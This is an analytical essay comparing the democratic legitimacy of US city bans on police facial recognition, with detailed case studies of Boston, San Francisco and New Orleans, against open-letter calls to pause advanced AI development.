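# City facial recognition bans and expert calls to pause AI: which has democratic legitimacy?

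## What does it mean for a technology ban to be democratically legitimate?

Since 2019, a number of US city councils have banned their police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. Since 2023, researchers and technologists have called, mostly in open letters, for a pause or ban on building the most advanced artificial intelligence. The councils passed their bans by recorded vote after local campaigns and public hearings, while the researchers and technologists acted as private individuals with no power to impose a pause or ban. Whether this difference settles which has more democratic legitimacy depends on what democratic legitimacy is, and political theorists disagree about that.

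Facial recognition is software that identifies people, or checks who they claim to be, from images of their faces. In a typical police search, an officer submits a still from a security camera, and the software returns a list of likely matches from stored photographs of known people. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes the bans, argued that this makes it cheaper and faster to find suspects and missing people, Biometric Update reported. Brian Hofer, who chaired the privacy commission in Oakland, California, told Fortune (2019) of a fear that the software would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance." A typical city ban, such as San Francisco's of 2019, forbids city departments to obtain, keep or use the software, or to use information from it. It generally does not cover shops, landlords or federal agencies.

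A pause call is a public demand that developers or governments stop or delay building AI above some level of capability. The best-known example, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. (Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and it takes enormous computing power.) If the laboratories would not stop quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium, which, unlike a ban, ends at a set date or when stated conditions hold. Some later calls concern superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The 2023 signatories objected to leaving decisions about building AI to "unelected tech leaders", and critics have made much the same objection about the signatories.

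### Lawful, popular, legitimate

Democratic legitimacy is the standing a binding decision has because of how the people it binds, or representatives who answer to them, took part in making it. It differs from lawfulness, which requires that the body that passed a ban had the legal power to do so and followed the required steps, and from popularity, which requires that most people want the ban. Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, ties legitimacy to the power to adopt decisions for a whole community, pay for them out of its members' resources and, ultimately, enforce them by coercion. An argument for legitimacy has to show why people who dislike such a decision still have a moral duty to obey it.

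A measure can have one of these properties without the others. Before the twentieth century, parliaments made laws on many matters that deeply affected women, who had no vote. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) discusses this as a standard case of wrongful exclusion. The exclusion can be wrongful even if the laws were valid. A measure can also be popular but illegitimate, as when a hostile majority wants to strip a minority of its rights. Public support also doesn't make a request legally binding. By early May 2023 the pause letter had 27,565 signatures, but no laboratory had a legal duty to do what it asked. Conversely, a properly elected council can raise a tax that most residents resent but still owe, and they can vote the councillors out.

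### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf starts from Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Government by the people is input legitimacy. Binding decisions should begin with what members of the community actually want, and people can accept the resulting laws because they are in some sense their own. Government for the people is output legitimacy. Decisions should serve the common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. Evidence about who spoke and who voted bears on input legitimacy. Fewer wrongful arrests or an averted disaster would strengthen the output case for a ban or pause, while unsolved crimes or a delayed medicine would weaken it.

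Scharpf does not think input alone is enough for legitimacy. Under majority voting, the losers have a reason to comply only if the majority gives some weight to their welfare, which is a strong assumption. Requiring everyone's consent would remove this problem, but a few people could then block any effective solution. Democracies therefore add protections such as constitutional rights, independent courts and officials whom voters can hold to account. Scharpf counts these as part of output legitimacy, so the term covers limits on what a government may do as well as what it achieves.

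Some theorists reject output legitimacy altogether. They argue that good performance makes a government desirable, not legitimate, since a competent dictator could also perform well. In a later German essay, Scharpf acknowledged that colleagues had attacked ranking output equally with input as a distortion of the democratic principle, but he went further and argued that output should have priority. He reasoned that the basic justification for having rule at all is that it achieves what people cannot achieve on their own. This dispute matters in practice because "We must stop this to avert a catastrophe" is an output argument, and those who recognise only input legitimacy will say that it doesn't settle who may order the stop.

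Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, added throughput legitimacy, the quality of what happens between public demands and finished policy. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt judges it by how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process is. For a city council, that would mean things like published drafts, proper notice of hearings and recorded votes. Schmidt argues that wide participation can make up for mediocre results, and good results for thin participation, but that good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, at least in the public's eyes. Corrupt, biased or incompetent procedure, however, discredits a decision regardless of how many people took part or how well the policy works.

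Schmidt counts protests, letter-writing campaigns and social movements as input when they try to influence elected representatives. Residents who lobby a council easily fit this description. The 2023 letter fits less well because its signatories addressed companies first and governments only as a fallback. Schmidt also allows that an organisation such as Greenpeace, or a prominent thinker such as Jürgen Habermas, can contribute to throughput by shaping how policymakers deliberate. A group can therefore have a place in a democratic process without an electoral mandate, but this doesn't settle how much weight its views deserve.

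### Accountability, and ruling versus advising

Most political arguments use "accountable" as praise, which makes it hard to test. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court or auditor. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, members of the forum can question and judge the account, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that without possible sanctions an official is merely supplying information. Sanctions need not be used, and they can be non-legal, such as a minister having to resign or bad publicity ending a career.

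Accountability is the duty to answer to people who can impose a sanction. Transparency helps, but publishing a document doesn't oblige anyone to read it or act on it. Consultation differs from accountability because it happens before a decision, whereas people give account afterwards. For example, in the findings of San Francisco's ordinance, the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, called for reporting that lets the Board and the public verify that safeguards have worked. The Board can change the rules after a bad report, and voters can replace the Board if it does its job badly. Private groups can be accountable too. Bovens mentions interest groups that must answer to their members, although those members may be a tiny part of the public that a resulting law would bind.

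The same test helps identify technocracy, which is rule by experts who draw their authority from knowledge and do not answer to voters. Suppose an epidemiologist tells a health minister to close the schools. That is advice, even if it is blunt and the minister follows it. It would be technocracy if the epidemiologist could close the schools and no elected body could reopen them, even if the expert's opinion and evidence were the same.

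Real governments also have many arrangements in between. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, relay Scharpf's point that all advanced industrial democracies delegate some decisions and can justify doing so. Their examples include central banking, criminal prosecution, technical administration and constitutional courts. A legislature can usually rewrite a central bank's mandate, so voters have some indirect control over the bank even though they never choose its governors. Constitutional courts are much harder to overrule, and their defenders typically appeal to the protection of rights. Assessing legitimacy therefore means asking whether anyone answerable to voters could have refused, not only whether experts prevailed.

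### Whose say?

All of this assumes a public without saying who belongs to it. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, has argued for the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he argues that people normally vote with their neighbours because neighbours tend to deal with one another often, on many matters, with deep effects and with near certainty, so they benefit from making common rules. Living nearby matters only as a proxy for those dealings. Where a state's choices affect distant people just as strongly, the same argument supports giving them a vote. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them.

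Goodin would leave purely local matters to local voters and give matters that cross borders to a higher tier of government, elected by everyone concerned.

The principle has still drawn much criticism. Robert Dahl, the American theorist whom many credit with its modern wording, saw a problem immediately. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, recount his story of a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on democracy questions how broadly to define "affected". If a choice affects everyone whom a different choice would have helped, then buying a candy bar affects poor people in South Asia, who could have had the money. People can also have a say without a vote. When acid rain drifts north from the United States, Canada can negotiate without Canadians voting in American elections.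 Miller adds that job applicants have a great deal at stake in an appointment and can demand fair consideration, but nobody thinks they belong on the selection committee.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which holds that only those subject to a law need a say in making it. Miller finds it the better of the two for deciding who belongs in the electorate, because enforceable law shapes people's lives and carries a risk of domination, and a voice and a vote give them some protection against that risk. Beckman (2023) argues in *The Boundaries of Democracy* that decisions call for democratic inclusion when they claim authority to regulate people's conduct, but not when they merely affect people.

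Enfranchising only those subject to a law makes the electorate smaller and clearer, but it excludes people downwind of a foreign factory, who are affected by the smoke but not subject to the law that permits it. Goodin also doubts that the electorate stays small, since states now claim the right to punish foreigners for acts abroad, including terrorism. Miller replies that such hypothetical liability does not shape anyone's life as ordinary subjection does. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which they think must supplement it anyway.

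The choice of principle matters for both technologies. A facial recognition ban restricts a city's own departments, but it affects residents, commuters, people whom the software might wrongly identify and victims whose cases it might help to solve. The all-subjected principle can include residents because they live under the council's laws as a whole. It is less clear whether it includes a commuter from the next town. An AI pause would bind a small number of developers but could affect nearly everyone. Fung and Gray also describe forms of influence weaker than a vote, such as speaking at a council meeting or writing an opinion piece.

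### Four acts and five questions

Banning a technology involves at least four acts: raising the issue, deciding it, carrying out the decision, and possibly revoking it later. The authority to do one of these does not include the authority to do the others. People who argue about who has the right to ban a technology often miss this because they treat the decision as a single event.

People do not need a mandate to raise an issue. A tenant and a Nobel laureate have the same right to petition, testify or publish, even if listeners give more weight to one of them. A mandate matters when they claim to speak for other people. If those people have neither elected nor authorised them, they are self-appointed representatives and need some other justification for the claim.

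Deciding is more demanding, because it binds people who disagree. The deciding body needs legal power over the subject, and its members need to answer to the public concerned. Miller calls the range of subjects a body may decide its scope. Oxford City Council, for example, can decide about rubbish collection but not health services. Officials who carry out a decision need delegated authority and can act only within its terms, and expertise is a good qualification for this role. In San Francisco, for instance, a department with a device that has facial recognition built in by the manufacturer must certify every year that it has kept to the rules.

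The body that adopted a ban can normally revoke it, as can a higher level of government or a court. Aaron Peskin, who sponsored the San Francisco ban, expected the city to amend it as policy evolved, according to Fortune. A moratorium is supposed to end by itself, but if its end depends on conditions, someone has to judge whether they have been met. Whoever does so has a share in the power to decide, whatever their official title.

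The five questions below apply equally to a city ordinance and to a pause, whether companies, a legislature or a group of states would put it into effect. They concern input and throughput much more than output. Whether a ban does any good is a separate matter and needs its own evidence.

1. Who could take part? This covers the chance to speak as well as the chance to vote, and it includes finding out whom the process left out.
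2. Who decided? The answer is whoever gave the demand binding force, which may not be the people who argued for it most loudly.
3. Who can remove the people who decided? If nobody can, it matters what other sanction they face, and from whom.
4. Whom does the decision bind, and whom does it affect without binding them?
5. Who can undo the decision, and what would they have to do?

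## How did city councils come to ban facial recognition?

Boston's ban took just under eight weeks from first draft to signature. City councillors Michelle Wu and Ricardo Arroyo filed it on 6 May 2020. A committee held a public hearing on 9 June and worked on the wording on 19 June, the full council voted on 24 June, and Mayor Marty Walsh signed the ordinance on 30 June. The draft, the testimony, the committee's report and the final text all survive, so readers can see who asked for what and whether they got it.

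At the hearing, Wu noted that the police commissioner, William Gross, had already answered councillors' questions about facial recognition in June 2018, and she thanked outside groups for many months of work. Boston City Council's *Ordinance Banning Facial Recognition Technology in Boston* (2020), the draft that Wu and Arroyo filed, cites earlier bans nearby in Springfield, Somerville, Brookline and Cambridge.

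In Boston, the immediate worry was an update to BriefCam, a program the police used to search and condense hours of video. Crockford and Falcon-Morano (2020), writing for the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), warned the council in *Proposed Ordinance Banning Face Surveillance in the City of Boston* that BriefCam's newest version included facial recognition, and that police could install it without asking the council. The contract for the older version had expired on 14 May, according to *Overwhelming Support For Banning Face Surveillance In Boston*, published on Privacy SOS, a website the ACLU branch runs.

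### The hearing

The committee met online on the day of George Floyd's funeral, two weeks after Minneapolis police killed him. The video call could hold 100 people and 118 were trying to join, so the chair, Lydia Edwards, asked speakers to sign out when they finished. She limited members of the public to two minutes each. Privacy SOS counted four hours of testimony, more than 50 speakers from the community and more than 30 written comments.

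Before the public spoke at the Boston City Council hearing, the committee heard from six invited panellists, all of whom wanted the ban. In the transcript, Edwards introduces them to Gross as the people who had helped to push the ordinance. The bill's supporters had largely organised the hearing, as is common in city politics, so the near-unanimity of the speakers is weak evidence of what Bostonians in general thought.

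A large part of the case for a ban was that public bodies were acquiring surveillance tools without telling anyone. Witnesses gave local examples, including two that did not involve police facial recognition. My'Kel McMillen, a youth advocate, said his neighbours kept seeing a drone and could not find out who was flying it. One night he saw police officers with it and took photographs. A public records request, which the city at first refused, showed that the police had spent $17,500 on three drones, and McMillen told the committee that the council had not known. Erik Berg of the Boston Teachers Union said summer staff had once had to sign in to work with an app that had facial recognition features, apparently without the knowledge of the school district's central office.

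Gross did not endorse the bill as drafted in his prepared opening statement. He told the committee that the department did not have facial recognition and did not want to watch residents in general, but wanted to keep the option of using it on specific crimes once it became more reliable. His examples included the Boston Marathon bombing, kidnappings, and missing people with dementia. He warned that a ban adopted without a full understanding of such uses "could be harmful and impede our ability to protect the public." He asked for a working session within 60 days to write clearer language on permitted uses.

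His position then shifted under questioning. Wu asked whether he would support a city ban until there were policies to rein in surveillance, and he said he would, adding that as an African American he could be misidentified too. He told Arroyo he wasn't interested in the technology until it was "a hundred percent", and agreed that even then the city should talk about it first.

Privacy SOS reported that no one, including Gross, had spoken against the ban. This matches his final answer but leaves out his prepared statement. In that statement, he accepted a ban that would last until better rules or better software arrived, but the ordinance has no such condition.

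### Was Boston banning something it did not use?

Several councillors described the ban as writing existing police practice into law. The city's notice of the vote, *City Council votes to ban the use of face surveillance*, likewise states that Boston did not use the technology. This was only partly true. Wu had asked Gross whether his department ever used results from other agencies' systems. Gross thought the state police, and perhaps the state Registry of Motor Vehicles, had facial recognition, and that it only helped assemble the sets of photographs that police show to witnesses. He promised an accurate answer later.

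After the vote, CommonWealth Beacon's *Boston City Council bans use of facial recognition tech* reported that Boston police had been sending photos of suspects to the registry, which searched its driver's licence and state ID photos for matches. Kade Crockford of the ACLU said this had gone on for some years and that the ordinance would end it. So the council took away a tool that detectives were using and that the commissioner could not fully describe when councillors asked about it.

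### What changed between draft and law

Police representatives attended the working session, held ten days after the hearing. *Report of Committee Chair* (Edwards, 2020) records that Arroyo and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group based in San Francisco, had proposed amendments, and that the police found the list of exceptions vague. The police also wanted to be sure that they could upgrade BriefCam, switch off its facial recognition and keep using it to find objects and summarise video.

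The police got little of this in writing. The final list of exceptions does not mention software with a disabled face function. The ordinance forbids the city from possessing any program "that performs face surveillance", but leaves open whether that includes a program with the function switched off.

The draft of Boston's ordinance let police use evidence from a face surveillance system when investigating a specific crime, whoever had run the search. One of the most important amendments allows this only if no Boston official produced or requested the evidence, so a detective may act on a match that the FBI sends unprompted but may not ask the FBI for one. Another requires courts to award legal costs to anyone who successfully sues the city under the ordinance, which makes it far more realistic for an ordinary resident to sue.

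The third amendment narrowed the ban on permits, although Edwards described it in the committee's report as extending the ban to private surveillance under a government permit. The draft barred the city from issuing any permit that authorised a third party to use face surveillance. The final ordinance bars only permits for use "on behalf of Boston or any Boston official", so it no longer covers a private company that wants a permit to scan visitors for its own purposes. Edwards filed the report and the amended text on the day of the vote, which left outsiders very little time to notice the discrepancy.

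Karantzoulidis (2020) reported in *Boston City Departments Can No Longer Use Facial Recognition* that all 13 councillors voted in favour of the ban. During the debate, Frank Baker asked whether it would have hampered the search for the Marathon bombers. Edwards answered that the city was not giving up video surveillance, only software that identifies people by their faces. Walsh took no public position before the vote but signed the ban six days later.

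The councillors voted unanimously but disagreed somewhat about what the ban was for. Michael Flaherty, whose family had got justice for a murdered cousin through video and DNA evidence, opposed the technology because it was unreliable, and said it would be "great" if it came to help public safety. Councillor Bok would have supported a ban even on software that worked perfectly, because she wanted residents to decide first what kind of society they wanted to live in. Arroyo told the hearing that the ban was not necessarily permanent and would force a public discussion if the police ever wanted the technology. However, the text has no end date, so it is a ban rather than a moratorium, and a later council would have to vote to lift it.

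### What the Boston ordinance does

The ordinance applies to every city department and to anyone acting for the city, including contractors. They may not obtain, keep or use a face surveillance system, or information from one, and they may not make an agreement with someone else to do it for them. The definition covers software that identifies people and software that captures information about them from their faces, which seems to include products marketed as able to read emotions.

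Most of the exceptions are mundane. City employees can unlock their phones with their faces, and police can hold a suspect's phone as evidence even if it has that feature. The city can also use social media to communicate with the public, use automatic video redaction software that can't perform face surveillance, and comply with a federal law on missing children.

The city must delete any data that officials collect in breach of the ordinance. City boards and agencies may not accept such data as evidence, but this rule does not bind the state courts that try criminal cases. Anyone can sue for a court order without showing that the software misidentified them. Employees who break the rules face consequences that may include retraining, suspension or dismissal, subject to their union agreements. Residents therefore have a forum for holding officials to account and sanctions for breaches, but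 both depend on somebody finding out about a breach.

### San Francisco's different design

San Francisco had passed the first city ban in the United States a year earlier, but as one clause in a surveillance oversight ordinance. Under the version that the Board of Supervisors passed, a department that wants other surveillance technology, such as licence plate readers, must first write a report on its purpose, cost and likely effect on civil liberties. A city technology committee uses the report to draft a policy and considers it at a public hearing. The department posts the proposal at least 30 days before the Board takes it up for a vote. Departments cannot use this process to get approval for facial recognition.

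Wu told the 2020 hearing that oversight of surveillance in general would move forward in a separate bill from the facial recognition ban, and Boston later adopted one. Under the text from the City of Boston (2022), the mayor submits a policy and an impact report to the council for technology that the city's general policy does not already cover.

A committee backed Aaron Peskin's bill unanimously, and 25 local and national groups supported it, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Statement on Unanimous Vote to Advance San Francisco Surveillance Oversight Law*. The Board first approved the bill by eight votes to one on 14 May 2019, with two members absent, then passed an amended version by ten to one on 4 June. Mayor London Breed neither signed nor vetoed that version, so it became law.

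Catherine Stefani cast the only vote against the ordinance each time. sf.citi's *Surveillance Legislation* (2019), a memo from a San Francisco technology association to its members, lists the questions she asked on 14 May. She asked whether police officers would have to leave the streets to do paperwork, and a police representative estimated that the work would take two to four employees. She also asked what would happen if the Board rejected a policy for equipment already in use, and was told that the department would have to stop using it. All the supervisors' questions in sf.citi's notes from that day were about the oversight process, which affected far more of what the city did than the ban on facial recognition.

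The supervisors voted on a package, and the polling that campaigners cited was mostly about the package too, which limits what the vote can prove about support for the ban itself. The ACLU of Northern California reported that more than three quarters of likely voters in the Bay Area supported laws requiring public debate and a vote before an agency obtains surveillance technology. They also objected to the government tracking people by their faces. In Massachusetts, Crockford and Falcon-Morano cited an ACLU poll in which nine in ten voters opposed such tracking. Someone could oppose it and still want police to run a single photograph of a murder suspect through a database, which both cities now forbid.

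The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that San Francisco's police had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017. As in Boston, the department was not publicly defending a system it relied on, which probably helps explain the lopsided votes. Outside the Board, Daniel Castro, the think-tank critic of the bans, argued that the city was more at risk of "becoming Cuba than China", stuck with outdated technology.

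The San Francisco ban also has gaps. It does not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves by certifying in writing that they need a particular technology for an investigation or prosecution. Residents can sue, but must first give the city 30 days to fix the problem.

San Francisco has kept its ban through later changes to the law. The city's Administrative Code now limits the ban to software and devices that the city issues, and allows departments to have products with built-in facial recognition if they cannot remove the feature and do not use it. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which let the police try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the Board, but left the facial recognition ban in the code.

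### Other councils, and one popular vote

Somerville, next to Boston, was the second US city to ban facial recognition. Its council voted 11–0 in June 2019, and Oakland's council followed unanimously in July. Madison, Wisconsin, passed its ban by 17 votes to 2 in December 2020, and Minneapolis voted 13–0 in February 2021. These councils all used ordinary votes to set rules for their cities' own agencies. Portland, Oregon, also restricted private businesses.

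The city council in Portland, Maine, passed a ban in August 2020, but campaigners wanted a stronger one and collected signatures to put it on the November ballot, where voters approved it. This ban has a better claim to direct participation than any of the others, since every registered voter could take part. It is also harder to correct, because under the city's rules, for five years the council could not amend a citizen-initiated measure without going back to the voters.

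Massachusetts had the densest cluster of bans. Five other communities in the state had passed them in the year before Boston's vote, according to the ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020).

### The evidence councillors relied on

The research that came up most often was *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested whether commercial face analysis worked equally well on everyone. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and labelled each by gender and skin type. They then used products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ to classify each face as male or female. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

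Buolamwini presented this work to the Boston committee in person, along with later results for Amazon. She specified that the task was gender classification. Police use facial recognition for a different task, searching for a particular person, and a system could be bad at one and good at the other.

Some of her listeners overlooked the distinction. Arroyo told the hearing that Black women were "35% more likely than white men to be misclassified", confusing an error rate with a difference between groups and greatly understating the gap. Councillor Julia Mejia said that the technology misidentified people like her by 35%, as if the study had tested identification. Karantzoulidis correctly reported the figure as an error rate for facial analysis, but presented it as evidence about identifying people of colour.

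Better evidence of bias came in December 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, published tests of facial recognition itself. Buolamwini told the committee that this study of 189 algorithms had found racial, gender and age bias in many of them. A finding of bias in many algorithms, rather than all, supports strict rules on which products a city may buy more directly than it supports a ban on every product. The ACLU also pointed to Robert Williams, a Black man whom police in Michigan had wrongly arrested. CommonWealth Beacon reported that police arrested him because of a faulty match to a still from a shop's security video, and that he spent 30 hours in a cell.

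The stronger argument for a complete ban applied even to accurate software. Buolamwini told the committee that the potential for abuse and the lack of oversight made the technology too risky, even if error rates improved. Crockford and Falcon-Morano argued that accurate software would let officials follow anyone across the city's camera network. A councillor needs no technical training to judge these claims about power and privacy. The experts at the hearing each had about three minutes to speak and could not vote.

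### How local were the campaigns?

City bans on facial recognition grew partly out of a national campaign. In 2016 the ACLU launched Community Control Over Police Surveillance, with a model bill that cities could adapt. The bill's central rule is that an elected council must approve surveillance technology before police acquire it. San Francisco added its facial recognition ban to this existing template. Media Alliance's *San Francisco Approves Oversight of Surveillance Tech* (2019) counted the city as the tenth US jurisdiction with a comprehensive surveillance oversight law.

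Brian Hofer of Oakland's privacy commission helped draft similar ordinances for Santa Clara, Davis, Berkeley, Oakland, Palo Alto and the Bay Area's regional rail system, Golden Gate Xpress reported. Cities also copied one another. San Francisco had modelled its oversight rules on Berkeley's, according to the City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019), which proposed that Berkeley add a ban like San Francisco's.

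National digital rights groups also took part. EFF met San Francisco lawmakers and signed the joint letter of support, then suggested amendments in Boston a year later. Fight for the Future started a campaign in 2019 for a nationwide ban on government use of facial recognition, and also promoted local bans. After the Boston vote, the ACLU's Massachusetts director called on the state legislature to "press pause" with a statewide moratorium.

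But national groups could not pass a ban themselves, and in Boston they had partners with local constituencies. The teachers' union spoke for more than 10,000 members, and the ACLU of Massachusetts claimed over 10,000 members and supporters in the city. The coalition also included the Muslim Justice League and the Student Immigrant Movement, and residents like McMillen brought grievances that national groups could not have supplied. Outside organisations provided much of the research and some of the legal drafting, but councillors whom Boston's voters could remove made the decision. Flaherty put the local view bluntly when he told the hearing that he wasn't really concerned about Cambridge and Somerville, only about Boston.

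### Milwaukee in 2026

Public pressure can also end police use of facial recognition without legislation. In Milwaukee, more than 60 residents attended a commission hearing on the technology, and the police stopped using it in February 2026 without a city council vote. The immediate result was much the same as in Boston, but residents have less protection without an ordinance, because the police could resume using it without a public repeal.

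## How well did the city bans represent the people they bind?

Parts of the case for treating a city ban as the will of residents are weak. Supporters often cite residents' testimony at a hearing and an elected council's vote, but very few people speak at local meetings, and those who do are not typical. Few people vote in local elections either. In New Orleans, the council partly reversed its own ban within two years, and police used facial recognition in ways that even the looser law did not allow.

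### Who speaks at local meetings

Massachusetts requires public bodies to keep detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston take this to include the name and address of everyone who speaks. Einstein, Palmer and Glick used these minutes in *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019) to study who comments on new housing. They collected minutes of planning and zoning board hearings from 97 cities and towns between 2015 and 2017, kept those about projects of more than one home, and coded each comment as for, against or neutral. They then matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file.

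The speakers were 58.7 years old on average, compared with 50.9 for other registered voters. They had voted in half of past elections, while the other voters had voted in 27%. Women made up 51% of voters but 43% of speakers. In Arlington, the only town where the researchers checked property records, renters were 39% of residents and 22% of speakers.

The gap in opinion was much wider. Of the comments, 63% opposed the proposed housing and only 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places chose to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable homes. The comparison is rough, since people can favour affordable housing and still object to a particular building. But even in Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep the law, only 40% of comments supported new housing.

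Age and sex did not predict which side a speaker took, so a hearing with a better mix of ages and sexes might have been just as lopsided. Einstein and colleagues attribute the imbalance to what people stand to gain or lose. Neighbours of a building site expect definite losses, while future residents often don't yet know they will live there and may now live in another town.

This explanation only partly applies to facial recognition. Future crime victims and people whom the software will wrongly identify do not know in advance that they will be affected, so neither group has much reason to attend a hearing. Organisation made the difference in Boston, where the ban's supporters had campaigned for months and supplied the invited panel. The study also covered planning boards rather than councils, and its sample did not include Boston.

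*Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) offers evidence closer to the bodies that passed the bans. The study used speech recognition and language models to transcribe more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities, including San Francisco, and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. About one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a council meeting in a given year. White, non-Hispanic people were 62% of speakers but 46% of other voters. Speakers were also about four years older, less often women and somewhat more often Democrats. When cities stopped letting people speak by phone or video, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. An online hearing like Boston's therefore probably lets more people speak without making the speakers much more representative.

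Many of the city bans passed without a vote against, but unanimity is common on city councils. Martin and Venugopal found that 87% of all council votes were unanimous, compared with about 10% in the modern US Congress. The share barely fell when they counted each batch of routine items as one vote, and it was no lower for final decisions than for procedural ones. If Boston is anything like California, a 13–0 council vote is roughly typical and is little evidence of how strongly residents agreed.

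Hearings are still useful for bringing facts and objections to a council's attention, even though they are a bad way to measure public opinion. My'Kel McMillen told Boston's councillors about police drones they had not known of, and his testimony would have been just as informative if he had been the only speaker.

### Who elected the Boston council

A council's claim to represent residents rests mainly on its election. On 5 November 2019, Boston elected the councillors who later passed the ban, with no national or state contest on the ballot. The City of Boston's official recount (2020) gives 66,983 ballots, a turnout of 16.53%, and its *Unofficial Results* (2019) lists 405,322 registered voters.

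Turnout was even lower as a share of everyone the council governs. The 2020 census counted 675,647 people in Boston, including children and others who cannot vote, and about 9.9% of them voted. BPDA's *Boston at a Glance* (2021), a profile by the city's planning agency, lists 98,031 residents, or 14.3%, who were not US citizens. The true share of residents who voted may be slightly lower than 9.9%, because the city later argued that the census had missed students and immigrants (City of Boston, *Mayor Wu Challenges 2020 US Census Count of Boston*).

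| Boston, November 2019 | Number | Ballots as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots cast | 66,983 | – |
| Registered voters | 405,322 | 16.5% |
| Residents (2020 census) | 675,647 | 9.9% |

Turnout also varied within the city, from 10.4% in Ward 14 to 25% in Ward 19. Four of the nine district seats had only one candidate on the ballot, and it is hard for residents to vote out a councillor who ignores them when nobody else is running. Lydia Edwards, who went on to chair the hearing on the ban, won one of these seats with 4,398 votes in a district of 42,903 registered voters. By contrast, Julia Mejia took the last citywide seat by a single vote, 22,492 to 22,491. The ban passed 13–0, so it would have passed whoever won that seat.

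Low turnout matters more if nonvoters want different things from voters. Zoltan Hajnal and other political scientists have found that renters, people of colour and poorer residents are less likely to vote in local elections. *Race and Class Inequality in Local Politics* links higher turnout to more minority officeholders and to policies friendlier to minorities. Sarah Anzia has argued that holding local elections on different dates from national ones shrinks the electorate and gives organised groups more influence. In *How Rich White Residents and Interest Groups Rule Local Politics*, a podcast partly about Anzia's later book, Grossmann reports that public employee unions and business groups often get their way. Police unions are public employee unions, so the usual bias in local politics does not obviously favour a ban on a police tool.

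Low turnout in Boston also didn't produce an unusually white council. The Dorchester Reporter (2019) called the incoming council the most diverse in the city's history, with women in eight of the 13 seats and people of colour in seven. Its racial make-up was close to that of the city, where white residents were 44.6% of the population in the census figures from BPDA, though sharing residents' backgrounds doesn't guarantee that councillors share their opinions.

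A turnout of 16.5% is weak evidence that Bostonians wanted the ban. It is a much weaker reason to call the ban illegitimate, because the same election gave the council its authority over everything else, so anyone who rejected the ban on these grounds would also have to reject the police budget. Voters elected this council six months before anyone filed the ordinance, so they chose the councillors without voting on the ban itself. Michelle Wu, who co-sponsored it, later became mayor, which at least suggests that the ban did not badly damage her standing with voters.

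### New Orleans: a ban and a partial reversal

New Orleans had extensive police surveillance before its council set rules for facial recognition. Starting in late 2017, the city installed cameras under a $40 million public safety plan. Dee Dee Green, who managed a community garden, noticed one flashing above it in 2018. "There was no real community engagement around these cameras, it just happened," she told the local news site The Lens for its investigation *Neighborhoods Watched*. She joined Eye on Surveillance, a local coalition that tracked the surveillance tools the city was using.

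The council banned police use of facial recognition in 2020. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022), the council acted after the police admitted that they had hidden their use of the software from it for years. The ordinance also covered most automated licence plate readers and devices that imitate phone masts.

In July 2022, during a rise in murders, the New Orleans council voted 4–2 to let police use facial recognition again in some cases. Mayor LaToya Cantrell had pushed for the change and called the software a "force multiplying tool" in City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022). Insurance Journal reported that the new ordinance allowed searches only for investigations of 39 types of violent crime. Accounts differ on the safeguards. Insurance Journal wrote that police needed a judge's approval,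 while the ACLU of Louisiana complained that the measure's supporters had opposed amendments requiring warrants and basic data collection, leaving the police to write their own rules.

### The live alerts

The 2022 ordinance dealt with searches after a crime, whereas live facial recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera. New Orleans police got it from Project NOLA, a private non-profit founded in 2009 by Bryan Lagarde, a former officer. Bars, shops, churches and householders host its roughly 5,000 cameras and pay for the connection.

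Lagarde added live facial recognition in 2022, and about 200 cameras have it, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). The software compares passing faces with "hot lists" of about 250 people. Some are wanted by police agencies, and Lagarde chose to track others because they appear to be involved in serious crime. When the system found a possible match, an app alerted police officers.

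Police used the alerts for about two years before the Washington Post revealed the practice in May 2025. This clearly broke the 2022 ordinance, as *Project Dystopia*, Agaro's 2025 analysis for EPIC, argued. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April because she thought they might be illegal, but she did not object to the technology. According to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*, she told a council committee that "we have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert". She wanted the city to run its own system.

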